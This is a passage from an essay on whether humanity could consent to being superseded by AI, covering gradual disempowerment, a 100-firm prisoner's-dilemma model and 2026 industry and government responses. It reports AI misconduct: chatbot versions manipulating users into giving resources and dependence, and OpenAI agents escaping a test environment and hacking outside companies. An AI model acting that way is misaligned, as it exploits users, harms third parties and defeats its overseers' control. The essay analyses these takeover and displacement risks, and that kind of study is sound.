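The Romans at least treated Nerva as if he had the authority to choose an heir for Rome, but nobody has that authority for humanity. The five questions we used to judge the value of consent in Newfoundland and Hawaii are harder to answer here.

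A world referendum would probably be the fairest way to decide, but even if 99.9 per cent of 8 billion people voted for a handover, 8 million would have voted against it. Shiller respects such people by letting them have natural children. But a woman who refuses to have artificial children would still be ruled by her neighbours' artificial children. Reproductive freedom could protect humanity from extinction without protecting anyone's share of authorship. Some successionists don't seem to want unanimity anyway. A biologist at the New York symposium told Samuel that only a select group of people would make it through a merger with AI.

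The voters would also know too little. They couldn't be sure that the successors were conscious, or that successors who were worthy at the start would remain so. Some of their information would come from the systems that stood to inherit. According to Kulveit, some versions of ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded users to give them resources, become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights. He expects later systems to be much better at manipulation.

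If Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, the voters could choose only its terms, and their agreement would mean about as much as a surrender. Kulveit instead thinks people could become much wiser, individually and together, and that humanity at its best might choose a handover after long reflection. That decision would be very different from the one people face now, and he thinks a handover in the near future would mostly happen through force or trickery.

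The hardest question is whether anyone could undo the decision. As long as people can take power back, they still direct their own history, and succession hasn't really happened. Once they can't, their agreement no longer protects their children, who can object, as Thomas Paine did, to the dead governing the living. So people could authorise a trial, and extend it, as long as they kept the power to stop it. It is much harder to see how one generation could give up that power on behalf of the next.

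Kulveit goes further and says that present people have no right to make such a decision for all potential future humans. This seems too strong, because people who never exist can't complain, though children who are born and then find that their parents have given away their say can. If nearly everyone freely stopped having children and the last of them left the world to AI systems in their will, no such children would exist. The dead might still have a claim if Kaczmarek and Beard are right, but as far as the living are concerned, this would be the least objectionable kind of handover. Shiller's proposal comes close to it, except that people would start giving resources to the successors long before the last human died.

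The successors might have claims of their own. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves or keep them in an inferior position. If the systems have interests, he has a point, but his argument supports equal treatment at most, since freeing slaves doesn't require making them rulers over their former owners. Equal treatment could still lead to succession if it included the vote, because a system that could copy itself a billion times could win any election in which each copy had a vote. People who don't want that outcome would have to settle the voting question before building such systems, or not build them.

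## Being superseded by AI without ever deciding it

AI systems could end up directing the future even if nobody wants them to. A company might let AI choose its suppliers because it chooses well, and a ministry might let AI draft regulations because the drafts are good. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that enough decisions like these could leave people with no real influence over their civilisation. This could happen without a sudden leap in what AI can do or an AI system plotting to seize power.

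### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason is that all three need people in order to work. We tend to overlook this because we have never seen any of them work without people.

Firms need workers, so they pay wages, and people spend their wages on what they want. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national output for over a century, though many economists think the share has slipped a little since 2000. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. If AI can do that too, workers may have no other tasks to move to. Their wages would shrink, and so would their influence on what the economy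 produces. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues sketch, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete, so automation might look good for workers in the early years. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone.

Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out because nobody was left to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much harm it did.

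Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse orders. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass. Automated forces would have done whatever their controllers set them to do.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a partial precedent in rentier states, which live on income such as oil money and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, repeats the comparison and claims that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about both countries. Many Saudis live comfortably and still can't vote their government out, which supports the argument better. Norway also has plenty of oil but is a democracy, probably because it was one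 long before it found oil in 1969. This supports the paper's advice to tax AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so.

Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. Most have stopped working and none will be called on to fight, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote in a system that working people run and pay for, and that nobody knows how long voting rights would last in a country whose government didn't need anyone to work. This is a fair answer, but it only shows that the fear is reasonable, and the theory remains unproven.

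The process would be hard to stop because each remedy relies on something an earlier change has weakened. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and voters get the government to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but people now depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If a later government cuts the payments, a strike won't hurt it because few people have jobs, and a protest won't worry it much if its police are machines. People could still try to win the public over, but by then AI systems may write and select most of what the public reads.

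*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms still needed people for a tenth of the work, those people could keep a lot of bargaining power, as dockers and air traffic controllers do now.

### Losing the ability to set goals

Most discussions of losing control to AI ask whether people can restrain AI systems. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that this skips the question of what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A patient in a coma has lost control because she can't set any goals, and a deadlocked parliament has lost it even with every member present. People can also lose control when they can't change a goal, as in the paper's example of a tourist who refuses to leave a blocked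 road and misses his flight.

Directing our own history has more to do with setting goals than with achieving them. People under AI rule might get everything they asked for, but they would no longer direct their history if something else determined what they asked for.

Humanity is especially vulnerable to being superseded without deciding it because, as Chin and colleagues say, it has no central authority and no explicit aims. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and copying each other. Humanity could therefore lose control as local decisions to delegate to AI, many of them sensible, add up.

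They cite a 2023 field experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X to show how AI might interfere with how people form goals. Switching on an algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the change lasted after they switched back to a chronological feed. This is weak evidence that AI sets anyone's goals, since people at X designed the algorithm, and newspaper owners have long influenced their readers too. But it does suggest that a ranking system can have a lasting effect on what people want from politics.

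Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Ranking systems that promoted whatever held people's attention might distort humanity's goals without having any plan for history. Human authorship of history would then end without passing to anything else.

### A hundred firms

Suppose 100 firms each choose whether to let AI make a decision that managers used to make. A firm that delegates gains 5. But each delegation costs every firm 0.1, including the one that delegates, because fewer people then have wages to spend on what the firms sell. If *n* firms delegate, each of them ends up with 5 − 0.1*n*, and each of the others with −0.1*n*.

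| Firms that delegate | Result for each firm that delegates | Result for each firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| 50 | 0 | −5 |
| 99 | −4.9 | −9.9 |
| 100 | −5 | n/a |

Each firm gains 4.9 by delegating, whatever the others do. Even the last holdout would improve its result from −9.9 to −5 by delegating. So all 100 firms delegate, and each ends up 5 worse off than if none had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

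Each firm acted freely and sensibly, but if all 100 had voted beforehand on whether they should all delegate, every one would have voted no. That makes it hard to call the result a voluntary handover.

The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If each delegation cost every firm only 0.04, all 100 would delegate and each would end up 1 better off. The firms would have approved this outcome, but they would never have voted on it. A surgeon must ask a conscious patient for permission even if the patient would probably give it. The people who lost their jobs would have had no say in either version.

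The computer scientist Edward A. Lee argues in *Are We In Control?* (2024) that even if every deliberate design decision is ethical, this gives little assurance about how a technology will turn out.

The firms would also find it hard to go back. A firm that returned to human managers on its own would lose 4.9, so the firms would have to return together, and each would then gain 5. But Kulveit and colleagues expect each firm to stop training people for work it thinks AI will soon do. If rebuilding those skills cost each firm 8, returning together would leave every firm 3 worse off. All 100 would then vote to keep the AI systems, although they would have voted against them at the start and their preferences haven't changed. So a late vote in favour of AI control wouldn't show that people had ever wanted it.

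### Takeover, displacement and a natural end

| | Takeover by force | Gradual displacement | Natural end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | AI systems, and whoever built or released them | A great many people and firms, each contributing a little | Nobody |
| Could people have avoided it? | Probably, by not building such systems | Yes, but mostly by acting together | They could perhaps delay it |
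| Could people reverse it? | Only by defeating the systems | Early on, but perhaps not later | No |

Gradual displacement needs no identifiable culprit, unlike the overthrow of Hawaii's queen, who could name the people responsible, or Torres's extinction scenarios, in which an AI kills everyone or talks them out of having children. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. It could still kill people. Kulveit and colleagues think AI-run firms might outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who guessed there was a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control and die out as a result.

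Even if nobody intends for AI to supersede humanity, people are helping to cause that outcome and might be able to prevent it. An objector who appeals to humanity's eventual end might overlook this and class the outcome with an asteroid strike, as a misfortune that wrongs nobody.

Each firm could truthfully say that the same thing would have happened without it. Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that adds an imperceptible amount to the pain of a thousand victims. He argued that they all act wrongly, because together they cause agony. The firms have a better excuse than the torturers, who could stop without losing anything. A firm that holds out loses 4.9 and barely changes the result. It seems fairer to blame firms for lobbying against a rule that would bind all of them than for delegating when there is no such rule.

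The example gives some support to Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable, because each firm does best by delegating, whatever the others do. But delegation in the example could be stopped, unlike the brightening of the Sun, because a fine of 5 per delegation would leave a firm 0.1 worse off if it delegated.

It would also be hard to tell when gradual displacement had become permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Delegation alone isn't enough, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. Formal authority could outlast real influence, so people might go on holding elections for decades after the results had stopped mattering.

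### Who could refuse

A government could fine 100 firms in its own country, but no comparable authority covers all the companies in the world that build AI. Some of their employees have recognized this.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request for an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

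The signatories asked for a way to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, which suggests that they didn't think a good way existed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as caught in the same kind of problem as the 100 firms. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that the incident had forced it to pause its model training. He later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". But a company that pauses for its own reasons doesn't give the others a reason to pause too.

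The letter's signatories know far more about AI than most voters do, but nobody elected them. Donald Trump, who was elected, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. According to the accord's text, governments might one day turn these steps into law.

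The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* adds that it is not enforceable in court, and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution".

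The accord is very unlike a constitution, because it gives the public no part in any decision. It also addresses a different danger. It aims to assure the public that the technology is "operating as intended", but none of the AI systems in the 100 firms malfunctions. Kulveit and colleagues stress that civilisation could drift away from what people want even if each system did what its owners asked. Gradual displacement could therefore happen even if the companies kept every promise in the accord.

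The public also hasn't seen the terms of some arrangements already in place, so people can hardly agree to them. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump signed an order in June 2026 letting the federal government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if their developers agree. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework behind the order.

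At the signing of the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't say who would sit on it or how it would work. Even a powerful committee would answer to the president of a country with about 4 per cent of the world's people, so it couldn't consent to a handover for everyone else.

A government could do more to refuse AI succession. It doesn't need other people's permission to stop its own companies from delegating certain decisions to AI, because doing so gives away nothing that belongs to them. The difficulty is practical, as Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least power. A few large countries would have to refuse together, but they wouldn't need to wait for a world government.

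### Whether history ever had an author

The strongest objection to all this is that nobody chose farming or industry either. People in south-west Asia began sowing wild cereals more than 10,000 years ago, and over thousands of years their descendants came to depend on them. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. If people have never controlled the course of their history, AI succession can't take that control away from them.

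Lee has come close to saying so. In *Are We Losing Control?* he argues that technology evolves much as living things do, with people supplying the mutations, and that we have much less control over it than we think. In Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), where he discusses his book on the subject, he admits that people who fear losing control of AI won't find it reassuring that we "never really had control".

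Even if Lee is right about where new technology comes from, people have done much of the selecting by deciding which inventions to buy, copy, tax or ban. Similarly, a dog breeder chooses which dogs to breed without designing them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems will take over the selecting as well.

People have also contested and redirected changes that nobody planned. Britain never decided to industrialise, but in 1833 Parliament barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers in the mills to ten hours a day. Chin and colleagues cite the ozone agreement as a case in which humanity as a whole noticed a danger, decided what to do and did it.

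Many people couldn't redirect anything, which is a difficulty for this reply. English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s lost, and Parliament made machine-breaking a hanging offence. Enslaved people had no lawful way to contest anything, though those in Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804. Control over the course of history has always been unequal and often brutal. But the argument from continuing history doesn't require everyone to have had a say, and excluded people have repeatedly forced others to give them one.

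Farming is a harder test because people couldn't go back. Once it fed far more people than foraging could support, giving it up would have meant mass starvation. If humanity kept its authorship through this unchosen, irreversible change, then neither feature can be what makes AI succession a loss of authorship, and that seems right. Chin and colleagues say that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. Farmers couldn't stop farming, but they could change their crops, their laws and their rulers. Permanent dependence on AI would be similar if people could still decide what the AI was for.

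An objector could also argue that if people can still intervene, as Kulveit and colleagues believe, and most don't, perhaps they accept what is happening. Rousseau might have agreed, provided they were free to object. But each of the 100 firms stays silent because objecting alone would cost it 4.9 and achieve almost nothing. Silence would be better evidence of agreement if people had an effective way to refuse together.

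The reasons people were able to redirect industry weaken the reply further. Strikes worked because mill owners needed workers, and governments extended the vote partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. AI might remove those needs. So although the history of industry is good evidence that people have had some authorship, it gives little reason to think they would keep it.

Bargaining power doesn't explain everything, though. Children under nine had none, and some of the people who campaigned for them were aristocrats who had little to gain. AI wouldn't stop people from caring about others, but caring was enough in 1833 only because Parliament could pass a law and send inspectors into the mills, though there were just four for the whole country.
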